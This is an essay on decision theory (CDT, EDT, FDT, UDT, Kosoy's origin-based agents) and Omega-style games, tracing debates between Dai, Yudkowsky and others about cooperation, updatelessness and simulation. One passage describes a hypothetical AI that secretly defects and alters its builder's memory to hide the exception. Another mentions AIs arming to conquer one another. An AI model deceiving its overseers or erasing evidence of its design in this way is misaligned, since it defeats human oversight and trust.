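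Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares have no neutral measure by which FDT comes out ahead. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes an explicit one, which is how well people in a population would do if they were all made to follow a given theory, perhaps through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is a new one called "personal decision theory", which tells agents to maximize a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility.

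Schwarz would instead get agents to cooperate by changing what they want. If two players each care as much about the other's payoff as about their own, each adds the two payoffs. Cooperating then beats defecting by 10 to 6 against a cooperator and by 6 to 2 against a defector, so even CDT agents cooperate. He thinks that, for this sort of reason, evolution may have favored people who care about others, and he would build an artificial agent to care about others too. Dai's rules exclude this solution because the paperclip maximizer doesn't value staples and cannot change its goals.

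## The updateless view: choose the policy, or the program, in advance

An FDT agent takes logical links into account and also chooses its policy without updating on what it has seen. UDT starts from the choice of policy. The agent keeps to the policy it would have wanted in advance, even after learning that doing so will leave it worse off.

### Why keep to a policy once you know the facts

Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging" problem, from March 2009, shows how demanding the updateless view can be. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You know the coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money. Paying now gains you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing.

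CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, although agents following either theory would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them early enough. An EDT agent would agree at any time before it learns how the coin landed, but a CDT agent would agree only before Omega examines it. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency and presents it as the main reason for UDT. A UDT agent pays even if nobody asked in advance. It acts as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make, including those it never had the chance to consider.

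The stranded hitchhiker is a less exotic case. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) assigns a value of 10 to getting home, −1 to paying the driver and 0 to staying in the desert. Once the hitchhiker is home, he does better by keeping his money, since 10 is more than 9. But if the driver predicts perfectly, a man disposed to pay ends up with 9 and a man disposed to refuse ends up with 0. If she is right with probability *r* about both kinds of passenger, the disposition to pay is worth 9*r* and the disposition to refuse is worth 10(1 − *r*), so it is better to be a payer whenever *r* is above 10/19, or about 0.53.

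The same reasoning can support carrying out a threat even when doing so harms the person who made it. Suppose Alice has threatened to hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Revenge will now only add to her losses, and it is irrational under standard game theory. Under UDT, she should take revenge if people rarely steal from someone with that policy, because she will then rarely have to carry it out. Many people who approve of the honest hitchhiker will probably like this conclusion less.

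AlephNeil offers a metaphysical reason to care what a policy was worth at a moment that has passed. He suggests that no moment is objectively the present, that no self persists through time, that a functionally identical automaton doesn't differ from you in principle, and that every outcome of a random event occurs in some parallel universe. On these assumptions, Omega's model of you is another place where you make the choice, and in the counterfactual mugging you give up $100 in one universe to gain $10,000 in another. Someone who rejects these assumptions can still appeal to dynamic inconsistency, but must then explain why an earlier self's preferences should bind the present one.

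UDT also has a drawback. A UDT agent's policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, but the agent always judges policies by its original probabilities. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* comments that UDT therefore "in some senses, does not learn". This does little harm if the agent initially gave its actual situation a reasonable probability. If its starting beliefs were badly wrong, it may keep making sacrifices for worlds that it now has every reason to think unreal. Several proposals since 2023 would let the agent revise some of its probabilities without updating fully on everything it sees.

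### Two numbered copies

Dai's original version of UDT compared single *acts* in response to an observation, not whole policies. It assigned probabilities without taking the observation into account, and relied on logical correlation to coordinate the agent's other choices with the act. In February 2010 Dai found a case in which this fails.

Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. You are number 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose different options, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

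To compare A with B, you need to know what each choice implies about your copy:

- Suppose your choosing A implies that your copy chooses A. By symmetry, your choosing B implies that it chooses B. Both options then appear to be worth nothing.
- Suppose your choosing A implies that your copy chooses B. By symmetry, your choosing B implies that it chooses A. Both options then appear to be worth $10, so you might as well choose A. But your copy reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so neither of you gets anything.

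Dai's revised theory, UDT 1.1, sets the number aside at first and compares complete mappings from numbers to options:

| Number 1 chooses | Number 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie. Since both copies run the same program, they search the list in the same order and choose the same policy. Each then takes the action the policy assigns to its number, and both get $10.

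The revision can also improve the agent's payoff when there is no tie to break. LessWrong describes a case in which the agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. Someone simulates what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices differ. The original UDT may take the $10 if its prior leads it to expect its simulated counterpart to take $10. UDT 1.1 compares "take $20 either way" with the other policies, so it always takes the $20.

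The solution depends on the two copies having the same code and the same goals. Agents with different code might list the policies in different orders and break the tie in opposite ways. If they also want different things, they may not agree on which policies are best. Dai suspected that logical correlation alone would not produce a fair outcome in such cases. AlephNeil restricts UDT to a single player, who treats every other agent as a machine and predicts its behavior from its code. The three-agent game is difficult for UDT partly because one could see Omega's agents either as separate machines or as further instances of the player's own reasoning.

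### Omega simulates somebody else

The submitter in Dai's game also chooses in advance, but chooses a program. The submitter gets more by sending a defector than by sending a UDT agent, which cooperates because it regards Omega's agents as reasoning the same way it does. The submitter and the UDT agent have the same goal and both choose without updating, yet they disagree about what the agent should do.

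Vanessa Kosoy (2015), in *Identity and quining in UDT*, traces this kind of disagreement to the way a UDT agent locates itself in the world. Her example is the "anti-Newcomb problem", a version of which had appeared in 2012. Omega fills the boxes by the usual rule, except that it simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place instead of simulating the player.

A UDT agent sees no difference between this problem and the ordinary one, because Omega is running the agent's code. The agent takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because the simulated UDT agent's choice has already put the million in box B. A UDT agent that could rewrite itself before playing would therefore do so, so UDT isn't reflectively consistent in this case.

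Kosoy thinks the agent is using too little information to identify itself, and she doesn't take this as an argument for CDT. The agent refers to its own source code by a programming technique called quining, and counts anything with the same code as itself. But whoever builds an AI knows where it is, for instance inside a particular robot, and has no reason to let it mistake itself for something else with the same code. She proposes that the agent identify itself by its *origin*.

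In Kosoy's terms, a "precursor" produces a "successor". The precursor may be a programmer, or an earlier version of the agent that is about to rewrite itself. A UDT agent evaluates a policy by supposing that its own code implements that policy wherever the code runs. Kosoy's agent instead supposes that its precursor produced a program with that policy, and calculates how much the precursor would have gained.

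In the anti-Newcomb problem, the precursor's choice has no effect on the UDT agent that Omega simulates, so the precursor should build a successor that takes both boxes. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, Omega simulates the successor itself and fills box B if the successor takes only that box, so Kosoy's agent takes one box.

A critic could aim the same trick at Kosoy's theory by having Omega simulate an agent that follows it:

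| Omega simulates | A UDT player gets | A player following Kosoy's theory gets |
|---|---|---|
| A UDT agent | $1,000,000 (one box) | $1,001,000 (both boxes) |
| An agent following Kosoy's theory | $1,000 (both boxes) | $1,000 (both boxes) |

In the second row, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty for every player. Kosoy argues that this is no defect, because $1,000 is then the most any player can get, and a precursor would gain nothing by building a different agent. Manfred, a commenter, objected that an agent following the theory could get the million by deciding to take one box, since Omega's simulation would then do the same. Kosoy replied that by the "correct" algorithm she means the one a rational precursor should build. The precursor can't change what that algorithm does when Omega runs it. Kosoy therefore varies only which agent the precursor builds, while Manfred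 varies the algorithm's output, as an FDT agent would.

The theory must also prevent logical correlation from returning unnoticed. A successor might guess that its precursor would produce an agent that reasons like the successor, and therefore like Omega's simulated agent. The successor's choice would then give it evidence about the simulation, and in some cases it would take one box. To prevent this, Kosoy has the successor imagine that the precursor produced a bare table of answers, which does no reasoning. Since a complete table would be impossibly large for most real tasks, she then replaces the tables with programs and limits the time spent searching through them.

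Dai also pointed out a difficulty that arises when a successor has more computing power than its precursor and can work out exactly what the precursor produced. To compare policies, the successor would have to suppose that the precursor produced something else, which it would know to be false. FDT has much the same problem when it supposes that a computation comes out differently. Kosoy suggested a possible solution, in which the successor evaluates policies using only as much computing power as the precursor had, but she said the question needed more thought.

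### Defecting in the three-agent game

Dai saw that the anti-Newcomb problem resembled his own game and asked whether Kosoy's approach could solve it. Kosoy answered that it apparently could, if the precursor is the submitter.

Suppose you send an agent of Kosoy's kind. It considers what you would have gained by sending various programs. Omega's agents cooperate whatever you send, so a program that defects would have earned you more than one that cooperates, and the agent therefore defects.

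According to Kosoy, the agent has enough reason to favor defecting if it finds no strong dependence between what you send and what Omega's agents do. It doesn't have to prove that they always cooperate. With Dai's payoffs, cooperating would be better only if sending a cooperator instead of a defector raised the chance that they cooperate by more than one-fifth.

Omega's agents have no reason to respond by defecting, since each still has an even chance of meeting the other. Your agent gets 6, the same as a program whose only instruction is "defect". Unlike that program, it can also take one box in Newcomb's problem. A submitter who accepts Kosoy's theory therefore has no reason to send a different agent.

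This conclusion assumes that your choice of program isn't correlated with how someone chose Omega's two agents. Dai noted that if those agents also reasoned from their origins, the right move could depend on how similar the designers were.

### Copies by descent and copies by coincidence

Another commenter objected that Kosoy's approach gives up an advantage of UDT. A UDT agent that finds its own code elsewhere in the world knows that both programs compute the same function, so it can cooperate with the copy even if it can't yet predict the function's output. An agent that identifies itself by its origin seems to lose this advantage.

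Kosoy answered that her agents do cooperate with many copies. If two precursors are in symmetrical positions, supposing that one produces a cooperator means supposing that the other does too. Agents that follow the time-limited version of her theory can also cooperate with an ordinary UDT agent, because such an agent is one of the programs their precursors might have built.

What matters in her theory is how the copy came about:

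- If Omega copied your agent after you built it, your choice of program determines both moves, and the agent should cooperate.
- If Omega copied *you* and had the copy build the other agent, your choices match, and the agent should again cooperate.
- If an identical program exists elsewhere by coincidence, building a different agent would have changed only one of the two moves. The agent should defect.

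Kosoy accepts the third verdict because a precursor following UDT would not build a UDT agent in that situation either. The precursor could get 6 by sending a defector against a UDT agent that exists by coincidence. This is a fair point about UDT, but two agents of Kosoy's kind who meet by coincidence will get only 1 each, while two UDT agents would get 5 each. Her defense is essentially the causal theorist's dominance argument, applied to the designer instead of the player.

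### A lucky draw

A later problem consists entirely of such a coincidence. Tapatakt, a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong, described a first version in *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* (April 2025) and then an improved one in *Lucky Omega Problem*. The improved version has these rules:

1. A programmer sends Omega a program to play a game. The programmer has written a general-purpose agent that tries to maximize the programmer's payoff, and sends that.
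2. Omega draws another program, X, at random from all programs of up to 10<sup>100</sup> commands, favoring simple ones.
3. Omega tells the programmer's agent truthfully whether X has the same code as the agent. It tells X "yes" in every case.
4. The two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, and only the programmer gets a payoff: 2 if both cooperate, 1 if neither does, 3 if only X cooperates, and 0 if only the programmer's agent cooperates.

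Against enormous odds, the agent receives the answer "yes". Should it cooperate?

A CDT agent that accounts for its uncertainty about who it is will cooperate. It would see the "yes" if it were X, and X's cooperation raises the programmer's payoff by 2 whatever the other program does. If it is the programmer's player, cooperating lowers that payoff by 1. It should therefore cooperate if the probability that it is X is above one-third. Tapatakt thinks the agent should be nearly sure that it is X, but even odds would be enough.

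An FDT agent cooperates because its decision function determines X's move and perhaps the player's. The programmer gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

On Tapatakt's reading of UDT, the agent should do what the best program in its place would do. That program always defects, because the programmer's choice of program doesn't influence which X Omega draws, and defecting gains 1 against every X. The agents that cooperate accept that the *programmer* should have sent a defector, just as everyone agrees about the submitter in Dai's game.

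A commenter on the first version made the conflict easier to see by imagining a pool of only two programs. Suppose that Omega is equally likely to draw either of them, that one cooperates on "yes" and the other defects, and that both defect on "no". With the payoffs of the improved version, the programmer gets:

| The programmer sends | X cooperates on "yes" | X defects on "yes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
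| The program that cooperates on "yes" | 2 (match) | 1 | 1.5 |
| The program that defects on "yes" | 3 | 1 (match) | 2 |

Cooperating wins by 2 to 1 if you compare only the two cells in which the programs match, but defecting wins by 2 to 1.5 if you compare the averages. With a vast pool, the advantage of defecting shrinks to the probability of a match, which is almost zero but still positive.

After discussing both versions, one commenter concluded that the approaches disagree about *updating*. Before the draw, X is a random program unrelated to the agent, but given that it matches, Omega has in effect made a perfect prediction. The commenter saw no hidden fact that could settle which standpoint an agent should maximize from, and called the choice "totally up for grabs". They preferred to update and cooperate, partly because the programmer could have sent a simple defector and chose not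 to. Asked about the counterfactual mugging, they said they would refuse to pay if the coin were replaced by a sum as easy as 1 + 1, but would probably pay if it were replaced by a hard mathematical question. Another commenter thought defecting was right and saw nothing odd about it.

Some writers reconcile updateless and updating theories by treating them as answers to different questions. Abram Demski argues against this in *Coherent Care* (2026) because he thinks an agent is essentially a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose. If he is right, an agent can't simply use one theory to design programs and another to act once it is running.

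Updating explains only part of the disagreement. Tapatakt also describes a "logical approach" in which the agent doesn't update but still cooperates. Many of the programs Omega could draw use the same decision procedure as the agent, and the programmer's expected payoff before the draw is higher if they all cooperate. A UDT agent that identifies itself by its code, as in Kosoy's account of the usual theory, would cooperate too. It supposes that its code cooperates on "yes" wherever it runs, so a match yields 2 instead of 1, and no other case changes. The agent that defects supposes instead that the programmer had sent a different program while X stayed the same.

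Tapatakt's UDT is therefore closer to Kosoy's theory than to the UDT she criticized. This may also resolve a puzzle Tapatakt left open. An earlier result seemed to imply that UDT should agree with a CDT agent that is uncertain who it is, and a UDT agent that identifies itself by its code does agree with that CDT agent here.

Tapatakt finds both answers strange. If the agent should cooperate, a program that can only defect does better than a perfect reasoner, even though nobody was trying to predict either of them. If the agent should defect, an exact match between two computations isn't enough to make one relevant to the other's choice. Tapatakt suggests the match may matter only when some earlier event led to both the prediction and the act. Kosoy's distinction between copies by descent and copies by coincidence is very similar, except that she also counts logical links between the designers.

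## Whether your choice is correlated with how the other agents were chosen

Submitting a defector to Dai's game earns 6 and submitting a TDT agent earns 5, if Omega's two agents would have been the same whatever you submitted. If your submission is correlated with which agents Omega has, the theories disagree about what to submit as well as how to play.

### Omega predicted your submission

Suppose Omega predicts whether you will send a TDT agent or a program that always defects, and then builds two agents of the same kind. You don't find out which kind it has built.

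This is a Newcomb problem for the submitter. Let *c* be the probability that Omega is right, the same for both kinds of submission. A TDT agent that knows both its possible opponents are defectors will defect too and get 1, so your options are worth:

- send a TDT agent: 5*c* + 1(1 − *c*) = 1 + 4*c*
- send a defector: 1*c* + 6(1 − *c*) = 6 − 5*c*

Sending a TDT agent has the higher expected payoff when *c* is above 5/9, so EDT, FDT and UDT then recommend it. CDT recommends sending a defector however accurate Omega is, because Omega has already built its agents and your choice can't change them. Against two TDT agents, a defector gets 6 instead of 5, and against two defectors it makes no difference what you send.

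In Dai's game, though, you know that Omega's agents run TDT, so the transparent boxes are a closer comparison. An EDT submitter who knows this also sends a defector, since the choice is no longer evidence about what Omega built. FDT and UDT still recommend sending the TDT agent, provided that Omega predicted what you would send once you knew its agents run TDT. People who would send a TDT agent even with that knowledge then usually face TDT agents.

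Dai's rules don't mention any prediction of this kind. Someone who suspects one would also need to know how it affected which agents Omega built. If Omega built TDT agents for the people it expected to send defectors, the case for sending a defector would be even stronger.

### People like you sent the other two

Now suppose that three people each submit an agent. The agents know which three programs are in the pool, but not which of the other two they are facing. A TDT agent cooperates if at least one of the others also runs TDT, because it then has at least an even chance of meeting an agent that chooses as it does. Otherwise it defects. Your agent's average payoff when drawn is:

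| The other two people send | You send a TDT agent | You send a defector |
|---|---|---|
| two TDT agents | 5 | 6 |
| one TDT agent and one defector | 2.5 | 1 |
| two defectors | 1 | 1 |

Dai's comparison of 6 with 5 is in the top row. If the three of you reason exactly alike, you will all send the same kind of agent, so the relevant comparison is between 5 for sending a TDT agent and 1 for sending a defector.

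With a weaker correlation, the answer depends on what the others do when they don't match you. Suppose that both of them match you with probability *q*:

| Otherwise, the other two both | You send a TDT agent | You send a defector | The TDT agent is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| do the opposite of what you do | 1 + 4*q* | 6 − 5*q* | *q* > 5/9 |
| send TDT agents regardless | 5 | 6 − 5*q* | *q* > 1/5 |
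| send defectors regardless | 1 + 4*q* | 1 | *q* > 0 |

These thresholds are low. In the first row, the others only have to match you slightly more often than they would if a single coin toss decided all their choices. In the last row, any correlation is enough, because a TDT agent risks nothing in a pool of known defectors. The thresholds depend on TDT agents reading the others' code. If they couldn't see what was in the pool and cooperated anyway, yours would get 0 from two defectors, and the first threshold would rise to 3/5.

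It is much harder to say what *q* is. A human submitter can't look up her own source code, and Dai asked in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* how humans are supposed to reason about such correlations when they can't set them up as well-defined mathematical problems.

A CDT submitter treats the other two submissions as fixed, but will still sometimes send a TDT agent. Suppose each of the others independently sends a TDT agent with probability *t*, whatever you do. Sending a TDT agent instead of a defector gains you 1.5 if exactly one of them has sent a TDT agent, and loses you 1 if both have. The average gain is 2*t*(1 − *t*) × 1.5 − *t*², or 3*t* − 4*t*², which is positive whenever *t* is between 0 and 3/4. So CDT recommends a TDT agent here unless you are fairly confident that the others will send TDT agents too.

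### An unrelated process chose them

Suppose instead that Omega brings the same two TDT agents to every game, whoever it invites. Your decision is then not correlated with their presence. All four theories recommend sending the defector, for a payoff of 6, at least if Omega's agents don't punish people for sending one.

An FDT submitter cares whether how Omega's agents were chosen depends on her decision. Here it doesn't, so it makes no difference if she happens to think like them. Dai's conclusion is right on this reading of his game.

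### How did two TDT agents get there?

Yudkowsky raised this question in his reply to Dai. If it is always sensible to send a defector, then whoever supplied the other two agents should have realized this too, and there would be no TDT agents to exploit. He had come to think that someone might defect alone and predictably get away with it, but only by acting for unusual reasons. Such reasons are hard to find, because people can't all do the same thing for unusual reasons.

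The payoffs for three submitters suggest an answer that doesn't require Omega to intervene. Suppose two people have sent TDT agents and the third has sent a defector. By switching, the third would drop from 6 to 5, and either of the others would drop from 2.5 to 1. Nobody gains by changing only their own submission, so three CDT submitters could end up with the pool in Dai's game. Even for CDT submitters, then, sending a defector isn't always the sensible choice.

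But each of the three would rather be the one who sends the defector, and they have no way to determine who that should be. If they can't tell their positions apart, the only stable arrangement that includes any TDT agents is for each person to send a TDT agent with probability 3/4. They then average about 3.81. Three people who took their correlation into account would all send TDT agents and get 5.

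Dai doubted that human designers are correlated in this way. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he imagined Omega asking two skilled people to each design an AI. The AIs first face some problems alone, including Newcomb's, and then play one prisoner's dilemma against each other with their source code hidden. Dai expected both designers to want an AI that takes one box in Newcomb's problem but defects against the other AI, because he saw no logical link between two human minds.

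Yudkowsky thought this contradicted itself, because Dai had used a single argument to predict what both designers would do and so was already treating them as strongly correlated. Yudkowsky added that if the first three meetings between AIs from different species ended in mutual cooperation, Dai would expect the next one to end the same way, even though the species had never been in contact.

The example of the species shows less than Yudkowsky wanted. After three cooperative meetings, I would expect the next stranger to cooperate whatever I was about to do. Similarly, I can expect Sobel's stranger to defect even if my own move is no evidence about his. Yudkowsky's first point is stronger. If a general argument leads me to conclude that I should defect, I can hardly suppose that the other designer would still have defected if the argument had supported cooperating.

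Dai's best response was that few designers would follow the argument. He reasoned that evolution could not have produced TDT and that only some people would switch to it after hearing about it. AIs built by the rest would then do better, since the TDT agents couldn't tell the two groups apart and would sometimes cooperate with defectors. Yudkowsky agreed about evolution, but he expected minds with many different starting points to converge on TDT. Neither had much evidence about what proportion would adopt it.

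### Small groups and large ones

Yudkowsky conceded that, in marginal cases, a small group of agents who choose alike might defect where a large one would cooperate. Your defecting makes it much more likely that your opponent defects if you belong to a large group, but only slightly more likely if your group is small.

To test this, let *s* be the share of possible opponents who choose as you do, and suppose that everyone else cooperates regardless. If your group cooperates, each member gets 5. If it defects, each member gets 1*s* + 6(1 − *s*) on average, or 6 − 5*s*. This is 5.95 when the group is 1 percent of the population, 5.5 when it is 10 percent, and 4.5 when it is 30 percent. The claim is correct, and defecting gives the group more than cooperating only when *s* is below one-fifth.

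Yudkowsky immediately added the qualification that if every small group reasons like this, the groups together form one large correlated group. Suppose there are ten groups, each a tenth of the population. Each expects 5.5 from defecting while the others cooperate, so they all defect and everyone gets 1. If they are all following the same argument, *s* was 1 from the start and they should have cooperated. But the qualification only covers groups that share an argument. If the ten had unrelated reasons for defecting, they would still get 1 each, and neither EDT nor FDT would give any of them a reason to cooperate.

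Dai used the idea of small groups to argue for building defectors. He divided the designers of AIs into three kinds:

- Some find Yudkowsky's view obvious and build TDT agents.
- Some find Dai's view obvious and build agents that always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.
- Some have no strong intuition, or prefer to settle the question by a formal method. Dai put himself and his readers here.

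An undecided designer's choice is correlated mainly with the choices of other undecided designers. Dai argued that if few designers are undecided, they should build defectors, because their choice will hardly affect how often the TDT agents cooperate.

With his payoffs, let *a* be the share of designers who build TDT agents anyway and *d* the share who are undecided. If the undecided build TDT agents, each of their agents gets 5(*a* + *d*) on average. If they build defectors and the TDT agents still cooperate, each defector gets an average of 6*a* + (1 − *a*), or 1 + 5*a*. Building TDT agents is better only when *d* is above one-fifth, so Dai is right about a small undecided group.

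But he is right only if the committed TDT agents keep cooperating, which requires more than one-fifth of their possible opponents to be like them. Suppose *a* is 15 percent and *d* is 10 percent. If the undecided build TDT agents, a quarter of the population runs TDT, so these agents cooperate and average 1.25. If the undecided build defectors, there are too few TDT agents for cooperation to be worthwhile, so they defect too and everyone gets 1. In this case, a group well below one-fifth of the population should cooperate, because its choice determines whether anyone else does.

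Dai also had doubts about his neat division into three kinds. Intuitions come from unconscious computations, which may resemble the explicit reasoning of the undecided, so the three kinds are probably somewhat correlated. He thought the AI itself might have to estimate the proportions and then decide what to become.

### Leaving a group on purpose

If small groups lose less by defecting, members of a large group might try to break away, for example by letting random noise decide what they do. Yudkowsky argued that this can't work because choosing to act on noise is itself a decision, and others in the group will have the same motive and make the same choice.

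Suppose three submitters reason exactly alike, and each rolls a ten-sided die, sending a defector on a 1 and a TDT agent otherwise. A submitter who rolls a 1 averages 5.05, and one who doesn't averages 4.51. Before the roll, each can expect about 4.56, which is less than the 5 they would each get if they always sent TDT agents. Raising the chance of sending a defector lowers the average further.

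This result depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma got 12 instead of 6, two exact copies could average about 5.17 by each defecting at random one time in six. They would still be following a shared plan, though, and neither would have left the group.

Defecting by accident is different from choosing to defect. Dai imagined a man with a brain lesion that makes him defect without realizing it but leaves his skill at building AIs intact. Surrounded by cooperators, he would take everyone else's money. Another commenter replied that the man was lucky, and that giving yourself such a lesion would be a deliberate defection like any other. Yudkowsky accepted that such an accident could benefit the agent, but only if it was rare and unpredictable. If it happened often enough, TDT agents would stop cooperating even with each other. The lesion example therefore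 doesn't refute his claim, which was about leaving on purpose.

In Dai's next example, he pretends to be convinced by Yudkowsky and never argues with him in public. He then deliberately builds an AI that follows TDT except that it defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Once running, the AI alters his memory so that he believes he built an ordinary TDT agent. No evidence of the exception remains, and his AI wins against all the others. Dai asked why he should change his mind, and said that even if he did, someone else was bound to share his intuition and resist persuasion.

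Yudkowsky answered that if building a secret defector is smart, AIs with good models of the world will expect other AIs to be secret defectors. Dai can destroy the evidence that *he* built one, but anyone can still work out the general reason for doing so. This seems a good answer to a clever plan that many people would think of. It doesn't answer someone whose conviction is very unusual, and Yudkowsky had already allowed that unusual reasons might succeed.

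### Independence as a limited resource

An agent can easily become more correlated with others, for instance by adopting a theory that many of them use, but Yudkowsky argued that it can't deliberately become less so. He therefore suggested that lack of correlation might be a nonrenewable resource, which an AI's designers should take care not to waste. Injecting noise wouldn't make the AI more independent, but the designers might be able to preserve the independence it already has by not giving it a decision procedure that ties it to a larger group.

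He also speculated about who might use it. Perhaps most AIs in the universe are accidents, and only a few come from designers who managed to pass on their own values. If nobody could tell the two kinds apart, the successful designers might profit from being a small group. Yudkowsky stressed that his understanding was shaky and that he would not try anything like this in practice.

Dai returned to the idea in 2015, in the comments on *Identity and quining in UDT*. If most agents in the universe are going to run UDT, they should be willing to cooperate with an agent drawn at random. Humans don't run UDT yet, so they might do better to build some other kind of agent and defect.

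Kosoy objected that this was a poor model of bargaining between agents in different universes, because an agent in that position knows whom it is cooperating with. An AI that fills part of its universe with things humans value does so for the sake of an AI with human values, and would have to do something different for a paperclip maximizer. Dai replied that he was thinking more of an AI from Earth that meets an alien one in space, where each must decide whether to arm. If only one side arms, it can conquer the other. If both arm, they reach a stalemate and have wasted their resources. Kosoy accepted this.

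Her objection still suggests that independence is valuable only to an agent that others can't distinguish from the correlated majority, as in Dai's game. If others could recognize the independent agent, they would defect against it.

The resource is also limited because each new defector reduces the gain for the others. A small group that defects among cooperators gains 1 − 5*s* per member, which falls to zero when the group reaches one-fifth of the population. But "nonrenewable" may be too strong, since people who have never heard the argument keep being born, and some of them will decide for reasons of their own.

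## Who moves first when agents can read or simulate each other

A defector earns 6 in Dai's game only if Omega's agents cooperate with it. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they didn't. They read your agent's code before they move, so they could defect whenever you send a defector, which would give you a reason to send a TDT agent instead. You could still send the defector and hope they cooperate anyway. The argument that followed in 2009 was about which side gets to treat the other's choice as settled.

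### A threat with two equilibria

Omega's two agents reason alike, so we can treat them as one player with two policies to choose from. They can cooperate whatever you send, or they can defect whenever you send a defector. Each cell gives your agent's average payoff when drawn, then that of each of Omega's agents:

| | They cooperate whatever you send | They defect if you send a defector |
|---|---|---|
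| You send a TDT agent | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| You send a defector | 6, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equilibria. In one, you send a defector and they cooperate, because punishing you would cut their own payoff from 2.5 to 1. In the other, you send a TDT agent because they would punish a defector, and the threat doesn't reduce their payoff because they never carry it out. Dai agreed that both were possible and asked how anyone could select between them.

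Dai conceded that with updateless agents one can't simply reason backward through the order in time. Game theorists would usually start from the last move, which here belongs to Omega's agents. Once these agents have your defector's code, punishing you only hurts them. By that reasoning their threat is empty, and you should send the defector. But this assumes that they take your submission as given. You chose it by predicting their response, which follows from a program that existed before you submitted anything. If that program carries out its threats, as an updateless agent sometimes should, you should have taken this into account when you chose what to submit.

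The threat can work even if it isn't certain to be carried out. If Omega's agents defect with probability *d* on reading a defector's code, your defector averages 6 − 5*d*, which is less than 5 when *d* is above one-fifth. If you send a defector anyway, each of Omega's agents still averages almost 2.2, so a failed threat lowers their average by only about 0.3.

Dai tried to rule the threat out by changing the game. In one version, Omega builds its agents after you have designed yours and never tells them that you exist. Yudkowsky answered that they might infer that you existed. In his view, you made the real decision to defect by submitting that program.

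In another version, you play in person. Omega's agents read your code and move first, and you see their move before choosing. A CDT player will defect. Omega's agents know this but still cooperate, for the sake of the games in which they meet each other. A TDT player would therefore want to turn itself into a CDT agent beforehand. Omega's agents could threaten to punish anyone who does this, and the player could resolve to do it anyway, so the same standoff occurs one step earlier.

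Yudkowsky thought the rewriting didn't matter, because a TDT agent with a reason to rewrite itself would have the same reason to defect without rewriting. Dai replied that rewriting disguises the agent, because the other agents Omega invites see only the new code. They can't punish agents that switched to CDT without also punishing those that ran it all along. If Omega mostly invites CDT agents, the threat of punishment isn't credible.

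Suppose a share *t* of players started out with TDT and would respond to the threat, while the rest will defect whatever happens. By the payoffs above, tolerating all defectors gives each of Omega's agents 2.5, and punishing them gives 5*t* + 1(1 − *t*), or 1 + 4*t*. Punishing is better when *t* is above 3/8. Vladimir Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, similarly argued that the disguise protects agents less as more of them adopt it, because anyone who looks like a CDT agent is more likely to be a convert.

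Some defectors can't be deterred. Another participant imagined a population of TDT agents in which a random mutation makes one child run CDT. Punishing him gives nobody a reason to act differently, because nobody chose the mutation.

### Logical order

Dai proposed replacing the order in time with a *logical order*, the order in which agents can treat one another's choices as given. Suppose A can simulate B, either by running B's code or by analyzing it reliably, but B can't simulate A. Under Dai's proposal, B moves first. B can choose knowing that A will respond, while A has to take B's choice as given. In Newcomb's problem, for example, Omega acts before you do but moves second in the logical order.

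Moving first is an advantage in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each may swerve or drive straight on. Swapping the two lowest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma gives a game of this kind:

| | The other swerves | The other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| You drive straight | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver can simulate you and you can't simulate her, you should drive straight. She will foresee this and swerve, because swerving gets her 1 and crashing gets her 0, and you will get 6. Being predictable has the same effect here as throwing your steering wheel out of the window while she watches.

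Yudkowsky suspected that moving second was always a disadvantage and asked for counterexamples. Commenters suggested warfare, where it helps to know the enemy's plan, and haggling, where each side may want the other to name a price first. Dai added rock-paper-scissors, where a player always loses to an opponent who can compute their move.

Yudkowsky suggested that the simulator in rock-paper-scissors might be moving first, by adopting the rule "rock if you play scissors" and so on. Dai asked what Yudkowsky would do against an opponent whose move came from a calculation too long for him to carry out. The rule only works for a player who can predict the other, as Dai's proposal implies. Dai's definition seems to give the right order in both games, but it doesn't determine whether moving first is an advantage.

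Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, reach a similar result with standard game theory. In their model, one player can pay to learn the other's exact move and then makes the best reply to it. If a subsidy more than covers the cost of simulating, the simulator always simulates, so the simulated player in effect moves first. In chicken, the only equilibrium left is the one in which the simulator swerves. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such as rock-paper-scissors, the option to simulate never hurts the simulator or helps the simulated player.

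Without the subsidy, chicken also has an equilibrium in which the simulator drives straight without looking and the other driver swerves. This fits Yudkowsky's earlier objection to Dai's proposal, that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power because it can always use less. Dai replied that looking away may not be so easy for a TDT agent. Its opponent might make the same decision for the same reason, or might not trust it because the opponent can't check whether it looked. Yudkowsky doubted that the contest was about computing power. Since both players want to move first in chicken, he expected that neither would, but he had not worked out what would happen instead.

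A player can hide its move by randomizing. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) consider a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A simulator that can predict the robot's random numbers wins every time, but one that learns only the probabilities gains nothing.

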